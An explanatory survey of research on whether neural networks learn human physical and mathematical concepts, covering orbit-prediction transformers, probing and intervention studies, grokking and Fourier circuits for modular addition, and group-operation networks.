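AI-Newton worked on a far wider range of problems and recovered the main laws of elementary mechanics. It writes its concepts as formulas, so it is not mainly a neural network, but it too has to find the quantities as well as the laws. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated experiments with balls, springs, slopes and planets, in which the program formed on average about 90 concepts and 50 general laws per run.

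The program defined mass by hanging a ball from a particular spring and recording how far the spring stretched. It could also define mass by attaching the ball to a spring and measuring how fast it oscillated. Physicists call the results gravitational and inertial mass. The program found that the two were numerically equivalent and kept only one. Mass therefore resembles a natural latent, as BACON's conductance did.

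The program built up the concept of energy in several steps. In collisions between balls, it found that the total kinetic energy stayed constant. This failed when a spring was involved, so the program searched for a simple extra term that would restore the law and found the energy stored in the spring. It added gravitational energy in the same way. The order and timing of the discoveries varied a good deal over ten runs, and the program still reached the main laws when some of the experiments were removed at random.

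The program's rules made some of these concepts much easier to reach than others. It turned any quantity that stayed constant in an experiment into a concept, which is a good way to find energy and momentum. It had a built-in category for properties that belong to an object and do not change between experiments, which suits mass and spring stiffness. It could generalise a formula from one ball to all balls, or sum it over all of them. Its operations were arithmetic, whole-number powers and derivatives, including the gradient, which measures how steeply a quantity changes in space. It discarded any law that followed from simpler ones.

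The effect is visible in AI-Newton's version of Newton's second law, which sets mass times acceleration plus the gradients of the potential energies equal to zero. Newton started from forces, and physicists adopted the form with potential energies long after him. A program that promotes conserved quantities and can take gradients will tend to find energy first and derive forces from it. Physicists recognise the result at once, so in this case AI-Newton reached our concepts by a different route. Fang and colleagues describe only the familiar concepts in detail, so it is unclear how many of the other 90 or so would mean anything to a physicist.

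### What narrows the choice

Data from a single system do not single out one set of variables, because any complete set can be reversibly scrambled into another. More data of the same kind cannot change this, but a greater variety of tasks can, because a shortcut that works for a spring may fail for a pendulum. Variety can also separate quantities that a single task would leave mixed. *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks* (2020) proposes a version of SciNet in which one network encodes observations of a system and passes parts of its representation to several others, each trained to answer a different question. If one answer depends only on a spring's stiffness and another only on its damping, communication is more efficient when the two quantities are kept separate, because each network then needs one value instead of two mixtures.

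Networks also need a pressure for simplicity, because some descriptions make the same predictions about every system, and predictive accuracy can't decide between them. Requiring SciNet's variables to change in steady steps in the planetary example and penalising variables that changed unsmoothly in the videos both supplied this pressure, and both moved the networks towards human variables. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops a similar idea mathematically, arguing that minimal solutions to hard tasks should closely align, and applies it to the resemblance between artificial networks and brains.

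The narrowing is real, but the evidence that it leads to human concepts in particular is weaker. People chose what counted as simple, and nearly all the tasks came from textbooks, where the human variables are known to work well. The lava lamp and the fire would be a fairer test, because no textbook lists what their variables should be. Chen and colleagues' program estimated that the lava lamp needs 8 variables and the fire needs 24. If networks of different designs, trained on different videos of the same fire, kept arriving at the same 24 smooth variables, researchers could not have caused that agreement by steering them towards a known answer.

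## What networks learn from planetary orbits and other known systems

Nobody knows what the variables of a fire should be, but physicists have two good descriptions of a planet's orbit. Kepler described it as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, so the path follows from the ellipse's size, shape and orientation. Newton described the motion from moment to moment, using a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For one planet around one star, the two descriptions predict the same positions. They still use different concepts, because the ellipse stays fixed while the force changes continually, and only the force explains what happens when several bodies pull on one another. Three groups of researchers have trained networks on orbits. One group extracted Newton's law, another found no sensible law at all, and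 the third could produce either Kepler's description or Newton's by changing one setting.

### A network with most of Newton built in

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used NASA's data on 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a graph network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for testing. The network treats the bodies as points joined by lines. For each pair, a small neural network takes the displacement between the bodies and one learned number for each body, and outputs a vector. The program adds up the vectors acting on a body and divides the sum by that body's learned number to get its acceleration.

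This design has a good deal of mechanics built in. Dividing by a fixed number for each body follows Newton's second law, a = F/m. The program computes one arrow per pair and reverses it for the other body, as Newton's third law requires. The network receives displacements instead of positions, so the law it learns can't depend on where the solar system is. Lemos and colleagues also rotated the data at random during training to discourage dependence on direction. They supplied distances on a logarithmic scale, where an inverse-square law becomes a straight line.

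These assumptions leave little to discover. Under the third law, two bodies accelerate each other in inverse proportion to their learned numbers, so those numbers must be masses, up to a choice of unit. In the real solar system, a body's acceleration does not depend on its own mass, so the force on it must be proportional to that mass. Because the force on the other body is equal and opposite, it must be proportional to the other mass too. The force is therefore m₁m₂ multiplied by some function of distance, and that function is the main thing left to learn.

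Lemos and colleagues ran symbolic regression on 500 examples of the small network's inputs and outputs. Among more than 100 million formulas, Newton's law of gravitation best balanced accuracy and simplicity. It also predicted the orbits better than the network, whose forecasts drifted from the true orbits after several months. Replacing the network with the formula and estimating the masses again cut the average error from about 9% to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moons. They acknowledge that the method worked only because of the assumptions they built in. Their result shows that the inverse-square law can be recovered from real observations, but not that a learner with more freedom would describe the orbits in terms of forces.

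### Forces appear when messages are small

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues introduced this method of training a network and then finding formulas for its parts. Training the network first makes the search much smaller. If a law has two unknown parts and each could be any of a billion formulas, a direct search has 10¹⁸ combinations to try. A trained network provides inputs and outputs for each part, so the parts can be searched separately, with two billion formulas to try in total.

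Their experiments also show when forces appear inside a network. They trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles, with a "message" of 100 numbers for each pair of particles. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, they compared the true force with the two message numbers that varied most. The R² was 0.004, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average. R² rose to 0.990 when training penalised large messages, and to 0.993 when the message was limited to two numbers.

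This happens because forces add. If the network sums the messages that reach a particle, and each message has only as many numbers as the force has components, the messages almost have to be the force, perhaps rotated or stretched. The penalised network was also usually the most accurate, so learning the more familiar concept generally did not make predictions worse. But the penalty did not always work. For charged particles in two dimensions, it gave an R² of 0.004, while limiting messages to two numbers gave 0.947.

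Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem without a known answer. Dark matter, which makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, gathers in clumps called halos. Using a simulation with 215,854 halos, they predicted the density around each halo from its neighbours. A human-designed formula that adds up all the mass within a fixed distance had an average error of 0.121, compared with 0.088 for the formula extracted from the network. The network's formula gives nearer neighbours more weight and adjusts for the halo's own mass.

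The new formula has seven fitted constants and the old one has three, which may explain some of the improvement. But the new formula also held up outside the data used to fit it. When the researchers left out the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings, the formula's error on those halos was 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network it came from. The distance-weighted mass is a good example of a translatable concept, because it was new to cosmologists but can be stated in one sentence.

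### Five samples, five nonsensical laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens, the units a transformer takes as input. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and no mechanics built in. They turned positions into tokens by cutting each axis into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and the network learned to predict the bins of the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

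Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict forces. Given 1% of the true force arrows for the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to express its predictions in terms of the masses and the distance. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas. One of them made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. The same procedure produced Newton's law in all five samples when they used a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

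The strange formulas mean little, because the search could use sines and cosines and had to return some formula. Getting five different formulas probably shows that the network had no consistent law rather than five separate ones.

Another possible objection is that an orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues had partly addressed this by rescaling the arrows for our solar system so that the masses didn't matter, and by giving the network two labelled points from each test system in the later experiment. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions do reveal both masses, and got another wrong formula, m₁/eʳ.

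A stronger objection is that the training data did not favor Newton's law over Kepler's description. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, and the researchers calculated each path from Kepler's equation for motion along an ellipse. Kepler's description was therefore exact for every orbit in the data, and a network could have predicted all of them perfectly without representing a force.

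### How the inductive bias probe works

Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe, for whether a network has learned a given *world model*. A world model is an internal account of the states and rules that produce the data, beyond what predicting the next item requires. They reasoned that a learner with the right concept should use it to generalise from a few examples.

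One of their test cases is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1 and can step left, step right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers decide what the state is, in this case the walker's position.
2. They invent a random label for each state, such as 1 for positions 2 and 5 and 0 for the others.
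3. They train a copy of the network on 100 sequences with these labels, and record what it predicts for other sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, using a fresh copy each time.

If the network has the concept of position, each copy should nearly always give the same label to "right, right, left" and "right, stay", which both end at the same position, whatever that label is. Sequences that end at different positions should often get different labels. Vafa and colleagues score the two properties separately, with 1 for perfect and 0 for uninformative. The transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, although its top prediction for the next step was always legal.

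For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are weighted sums of these. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

The test has an advantage over ordinary probes because it depends only on whether two inputs share a state, not on how the state is written down. It would treat an Othello board the same way whether the pieces were labelled "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". But researchers still have to propose the state, and a poor result does not prove that the concept is missing. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 some orbits and a few force values, without saying that the values were forces, and the models mostly failed to fill in the missing values. Their training data must have included Newton's law many times, so they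 had some form of the concept but did not apply it.

### Legal moves or the whole board?

On the inductive bias probe, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves had made the network no better at generalising in terms of the board, even though 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves.

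Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were tracking the set of legal moves instead. They trained a Mamba network, a newer design, to output the board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the right ones. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was also higher when the boards had different legal moves (0.63) than when they had the same ones (0.46).

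The inductive bias probe measures something different from the earlier probing and editing experiments on OthelloGPT, which its result seems to contradict. The earlier experiments show that a finished network encodes the board and uses it for its original task. The inductive bias probe trains the network on a new task and measures which of its existing features the new task uses. Legal moves may be easier to reuse because the network's output already depends on them. The original task also creates little need for the network to compute the complete board. The network receives the full list of moves at every turn, so it can stop computing the board once it has identified the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had found signs of such shortcuts near the end of games.

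The test may also be rather harsh. A network that encodes each of the 64 squares separately would sensibly give similar labels to two boards that differ in one square, but it would lose points for this because the random labels ignore similarity. Boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike in general, which could account for part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.46. Earlier training helped a great deal when the new task was a natural one. The trained transformer judged which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one. So the network had learned a lot about the board, but it did not automatically use that knowledge on a new task.

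### Kepler with a long context, Newton with a short one

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit transformer's failure to its bins. Before training, bin 3,500 is no more closely related to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, so the network has to learn from data that the bins form a line. They applied linear probes to the network that Vafa's group had released, and recovered the coordinates of the bins with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. They argue that a network without accurate positions can't calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on distance.

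In a smaller experiment on sine waves, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The diagnosis is plausible but incomplete, because the original network predicted positions almost perfectly and so must have had accurate positions in some form. Liu and colleagues concede that it might have stored them in a way that a linear probe misses, as happened with the first probes of OthelloGPT.

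To fix this, they supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. At first this made long forecasts worse, because small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed the problem, and with well-chosen settings the new networks predicted better than those with bins at every dataset size.

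Newton's law still did not appear until the researchers reduced the context, which is the number of past positions available to the network. They probed for two sets of quantities. One was the strength and components of the force. The other was the ellipse's dimensions and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun. The approximate results for the shortest and longest contexts were:

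| Context | R² for force | R² for ellipse | Forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

A simple approximation shows why a short context favours the force. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, and Δt is the time between observations, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The only other quantity needed is the acceleration a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two positions are enough in principle to work out the whole ellipse, but using the force is a much shorter calculation. With 100 noisy positions, a network can instead average out the errors by fitting an ellipse to all of them, and then continue the curve.

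Both descriptions come from human science, so each network's concepts match human ones even though the two networks differ from each other. A researcher who had probed only for force would have concluded that the network with the long context had learned physics only imperfectly, when it matched Kepler's description almost perfectly.

The Keplerian network also predicted better, so choosing the context length purely for accuracy would have led researchers to ellipses. Newton's concept emerged only when they withheld most of the data. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis quite well. The ellipse's shape and orientation have the redundancy the hypothesis requires, because they can be worked out from any reasonably long stretch of the orbit, whereas the force is different at every point.

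*Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019) trained a program on the orbits of six bodies, from Mercury to Jupiter. The program learned a single function of successive positions and predicted new orbits with it, without using or learning Newton's laws. The function is a version of the Lagrangian, which physicists also use to describe motion.

Liu and colleagues admit that their probes work only for someone who knows what to look for. They tested for ellipses because Kepler had already described them. Their simulations were also simpler than the earlier ones, with one planet, one time step and a star of fixed mass.

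Such a network can also improve without a change of coordinates. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and a transformer of about the same size, but also trained it to report each planet's angular momentum. Its forecasts improved, even though it did not use the extra output to make them. The researchers warn that a model can get better at reporting a physical quantity without getting better at long forecasts.

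### Encoded but not used

Liu and colleagues' probes also don't show whether the networks use the quantities they encode. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested this for conserved quantities such as energy. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its present one. A linear probe recovered the energy from the network's activity with an R² of 1.00. They then took the activity for one state, replaced the part that encoded energy with the value from another state, and let the network finish its prediction. If the network had used the energy, its output should have shifted towards the second state's energy, but the correlation between the two was −0.01.

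This makes sense, because a pendulum's angle and speed already determine what it does next, and its energy, which is a function of the two, adds no information. Liao and Cao then trained a new output on the same internal activity to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy. The same replacement now changed the output as expected, with a correlation of 0.97.

They found the same pattern in Poseidon-B, a network with 158 million adjustable numbers that other researchers had trained to simulate fluids. Its activity encoded kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92. Replacing the encoded energy had almost no effect on the network's own prediction (a correlation of 0.06) but a large effect on a newly trained output (0.85). The pattern was weaker for a planet under an inverse-square force, with an R² of 0.80 and correlations of −0.02 and 0.39.

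The positive half of this result partly follows from the training, because an output trained to report energy will depend on the activity that encodes it. The negative half is more informative but not conclusive. Liao and Cao found that networks can store a conserved quantity in several redundant copies, so replacing one copy may leave the network using the others. They got the same result, though, when they replaced up to 16 directions at once. Comparing separately trained networks avoids both problems. On a simulated wave, a network trained to predict the next state encoded the energy with an R² of 0.13, while one trained on a target that depends on energy reached 0.99.

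Liao and Cao also trained twelve models on a task that offered a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the correct quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. On data where the shortcut no longer worked, the six models that depended on it had an accuracy of 0.14, while the six that used the correct quantity scored 1.00. The replacement test had separated the two groups in advance. The task was artificial and designed to produce such a split, but the result shows how badly a probe can mislead someone deciding whether to trust a model.

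### What accurate prediction requires

To predict perfectly, a network must distinguish any two histories that lead to different next observations in its training data. It does not have to do so in the terms a physicist would use, or distinguish any other histories.

Sometimes two laws fit the same data equally well. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. In suitable units, both give an inward acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1, so an object circling at that distance moves identically under either law. Even an endless, perfectly accurate recording of the circle would not show which law applies. If the object is instead released from rest at a distance of 2, gravity gives an acceleration of 1/4 and the spring gives 2. After 0.4 units of time, the two positions differ by about 0.14.

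Non-circular orbits rule out a spring-like force, which would put the attracting body at the centre of the ellipse rather than at a focus. But no recording of a single planet can distinguish Kepler's description from Newton's, because both give the same positions. Recordings of several bodies that strongly attract one another could, because simple ellipses would predict their positions poorly.

A system can succeed at a practical task even when it predicts poorly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three leading systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum, using an internal model of how the machine moves. Systems that worked from camera images could earn high rewards even though their internal forecasts went wrong within a few steps. In one of these systems, other parts compensated for the poor model.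 When the researchers removed those parts and relied on the internal model alone, performance dropped sharply on the pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart.

Prediction does force a particular concept on a network when the correct answer is that concept in another form. *Autonomous Emergence of Hamiltonian in Deep Generative Models* (2026) uses an example from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. To do this, a network has to learn the direction in which a slightly noisy example becomes more probable. For a physical system at a steady temperature T, the probability of an arrangement x with energy E(x) is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is a constant. The direction is then

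∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x) / kT

and −∇E is the force. A network that removes small amounts of noise accurately has therefore learned the forces, up to a constant factor, even if its training data were only snapshots and nobody mentioned a force. The network with two past positions was in a similar situation, because the acceleration was nearly all it had to add. In both cases, the choice of task made the human concept hard to avoid.

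## Small networks taken apart: how they learned to add

Researchers who probe a network for forces or ellipses have to guess the concept first. But if the network is small enough, they can trace the whole calculation from input to output and see which quantities it uses. The most studied task is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. With a modulus of p, you add two numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by p. If p is 7, for example, 3 + 6 gives 9, which leaves a remainder of 2.

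### Numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

The trained network places the numbers on a circle. For some whole number k, the frequency, it turns the number a into the angle 2πka/p. It then adds the angles of a and b with an identity from school trigonometry,

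cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching identity for sines. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, including zero, and a candidate answer c produces such an angle only if it is correct.

Take a = 3, b = 6 and p = 7. With k = 1, each number is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, further round than the one before. The angle for 3 is 154.3° and the angle for 6 is 308.6°. They add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2. The scores for k = 1 and two other frequencies are:

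| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to find the answer, but the margin between the right answer and its neighbours shrinks as p grows. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

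Representing numbers as angles is a translatable concept. Nobody adds this way by hand, but anyone who can read a clock will recognise the picture, and the method is standard Fourier analysis, the branch of mathematics that describes patterns as sums of waves. The concept arguably even matches ours, because mathematicians often think of modular addition as rotation. The investigators' mathematical training helped them find it. They noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs changed, and they knew which mathematical tool would extract the frequencies.

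### Sudden success, gradual learning

A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs with this sum, the network's error fell by about four-fifths. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the error much larger, but removing any other frequency did not increase it. The network therefore uses these five frequencies, unlike the network that encoded a pendulum's energy but did not use it.

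The trigonometric identities require multiplication, but an ordinary unit in the network only adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the original account did not explain how a layer of such units multiplied. It proposes that the units together approximate an integral, much as you can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin strips.

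These networks soon answer every training example correctly but do badly on new pairs. Thousands of passes through the data later, their accuracy on new pairs suddenly jumps to nearly 100%, a pattern researchers call *grokking*. To see what happens in between, Nanda and colleagues measured the network's error on the training examples when the five frequencies were removed. This error began to rise after about 1,400 passes, long before the jump at around 10,000, so the network was already starting to rely on the waves. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks did not grok.

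So the network began with something like the delivery firm's table of arbitrary codes and replaced it with something like coordinates. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly describes a memorising circuit competing with a generalising one.

The waves can be present even in a network that never succeeds. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained simpler networks on addition with p = 97 and replaced up to 30% of the training answers with wrong ones. At 30%, the networks got only 0.40% of new pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then measured each unit's main frequency and its phase (how far the wave is shifted), and replaced the unit's weights with perfect waves of the same frequency and phase. Accuracy rose to 95.8%. Swaroop supplied the shape of the waves, but the phase relationships that make the method work came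 from the networks, so they contained most of a correct method even though their answers didn't show it.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method of adding angles the clock, and report that a modest change in design leads to a different one. A transformer has a component called attention, which decides how much each input should count and can also multiply quantities together. When they fixed the attention so that every input always counted equally, the networks still placed numbers on circles, but they found the midpoint between a and b instead of adding the angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the disc the midpoint is in. The score becomes

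|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 3 + 6 with p = 7 and k = 1, it reduces the right answer's score from 1 to 0.22. With k = 2 the factor is 0.90, so a second circle makes up for the low score from the first. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint exactly at the centre, so they look the same on a single circle. One pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it three.

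For each circle in this network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. As the researchers gradually restored normal attention, networks switched quite abruptly from pizza to clock, though some seemed to use both.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, arranged their numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Zhong and colleagues set a strict standard for a clean circle, so some of the rest may have used untidy circles. They all added correctly. Readers of reports that focus on the tidy cases could easily conclude that every network learns the clock method.

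### One method or several?

Two later papers argue that the differences are mostly superficial. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each wave favours a group of answers, and only the right answer is in every group. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers found this in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks.

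Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the networks Zhong's group had published and found that the supposed clock network contained the same disc of midpoints as the pizza network. They conclude that the clock, as originally described, does not occur naturally. Their proof assumes that each unit in the first layer receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, which rules out multiplying the two. Measurements on many networks support this assumption as a good approximation. But Zhong's group had found clear differences in how the two designs responded to changes in their inputs, so the networks may share the disc and still differ in detail.

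Whether the networks agree therefore depends on how closely you look. The ones that researchers have explained all combine waves of several frequencies, but they differ in which frequencies they use and in the shape of the waves, which were nearly square in Swaroop's networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that frequencies compete within each unit during training, and that the random starting weights largely determine which one dominates. No frequency is more correct than the rest, because doubling every number in a correct sum gives another correct sum and turns one frequency into another. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 6 = 2 becomes 6 + 5 = 4.

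The evidence suggests that the networks' agreement is due more to the task than to a shared inductive bias. Swaroop notes that the same method has appeared in learners that are not neural networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image generator that received the numbers as pictures. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) cautions that showing waves suit the task does not explain why training finds them. He's group offers an explanation for simple two-layer networks.

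### Two explanations of the same shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that you can combine and undo. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form another, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 120. Researchers train a network to predict the result for some of the 14,400 possible pairs, then test it on the rest. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out that the test contains only new combinations of rearrangements the network has already seen, so the network can succeed only by learning the rule.

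Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks do this with matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each rearrangement a so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the rearrangements. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b and gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

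where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula becomes twice the cosine score given earlier. Two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's outputs, and keeping only that part reduced its error by 70%. Different networks chose different sets of matrices. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence that networks share general principles but not the exact circuits.

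Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. They found units that check where individual cards go. One such unit might test whether the ace ends up on top. The first rearrangement moves the ace to one of five positions, which the unit gives the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The second rearrangement brings the card in one of these positions to the top, and the unit gives that position the same value as before but with the opposite sign. If the two positions are the same, the ace ends up on top and the two values cancel. With 25 tests of this kind, one for each combination of card and final position, a network can identify any rearrangement.

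Almost every unit in their 228 networks, which handled five or six cards, showed this general kind of pattern. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They also changed the units to output the size of their total, whether positive or negative. This should help a unit that checks for exact cancellation, and the networks' error did fall.

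The two accounts were hard to tell apart because they predict almost the same outputs. For one set of matrices that Chughtai's group found, the trace is one less than the number of cards that the right answer and c put in the same place. So a network that counts matching cards would seem, from its scores, to be multiplying matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had found part of the answer. With four cards, for example, each corner of a tetrahedron can stand for a card, and every rearrangement of the cards then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. You can describe the network's activity by the matrix for that movement or by where each corner goes. Their account also explains why networks with five cards learned one set of matrices more often than another of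 the same size. A full circuit needs at least 25 units for the more common set and at least 100 for the other.

The researchers tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. If an explanation is complete, a program should be able to use it to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. For 45 of 100 networks, the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. For about half the networks, it gave no guarantee. The explanation based on card positions alone gave no guarantee for any network.

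Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the card-position account could not describe, and the results still supported that account. Such interventions are therefore more reliable for refuting an explanation than for confirming one.

### Addition inside language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, alongside everything else. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, like points on a coiled spring. The distance along the spring gives a number's size. If the spring makes one turn every ten numbers, the angle gives the last digit. Changing the helix changed the models' answers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the clock method.

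*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes instead that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual units respond to narrow conditions, such as the result falling in a certain range or having a certain pattern of digits, and their combined effect favours the right answer.

The two findings may be compatible. A unit that responds to results ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so a search for waves would pick it up. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the question as still open. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts such as the months, although a circle would suit them well. Llama seems to have picked up this habit from human writing, while the small networks had no human examples and found circles.

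### The advantages of a toy problem

Exact recovery shows that a network can arrive at a compact mathematical idea from only arbitrary symbols and right answers. But the researchers had unusual advantages. They could run every possible input, the networks typically had about a hundred to a thousand units in their main layer, and mathematicians had studied groups for more than a century. Even so, Stander and colleagues had to work hard to find out why their explanation differed from the earlier one. They advise treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly.

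The shortage of explanations also limits what we can conclude from the ones that succeeded. Researchers recognised waves, matrices and card positions because mathematics already had names for them. A network that used an unnamed idea would probably have gone unexplained. Wu's group examined the networks that their account did not fit, which combined rearrangements just as accurately as the others. Many had an irregular version of the same circuit, and some of these had larger weights and less confident answers. These networks seem to use a familiar method clumsily rather than an alien one.

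## Comparing the insides of large models with each other and with people

Researchers have traced the whole calculation inside a model that does modular addition, but nobody has done this for a model with billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers can still give two large models the same inputs and check whether the models organise them in similar ways. Unlike probing, this doesn't require guessing a concept first.

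### Who is near whom

Every model places some inputs close together and others far apart, and researchers can compare these arrangements even when the models use different coordinates. They can't compare the activity number by number, because one model may represent each input with 768 numbers and another with 4,096. Even in two models of the same size, there is no reason to expect the seventh number to represent the same thing.

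Suppose a vision model receives photographs of five items and a language model receives a caption for each. To keep the arithmetic easy, we can assume each model represents an item with a single number.

| Item | Vision model | Two nearest | Language model | Two nearest | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf | 0 | dog, cat | 0 | cat, dog | 2 |
| Dog | 1 | wolf, cat | 40 | cat, car | 1 |
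| Cat | 3 | dog, wolf | 30 | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Bus | 8 | car, cat | 90 | car, dog | 1 |
| Car | 10 | bus, cat | 70 | bus, dog | 1 |

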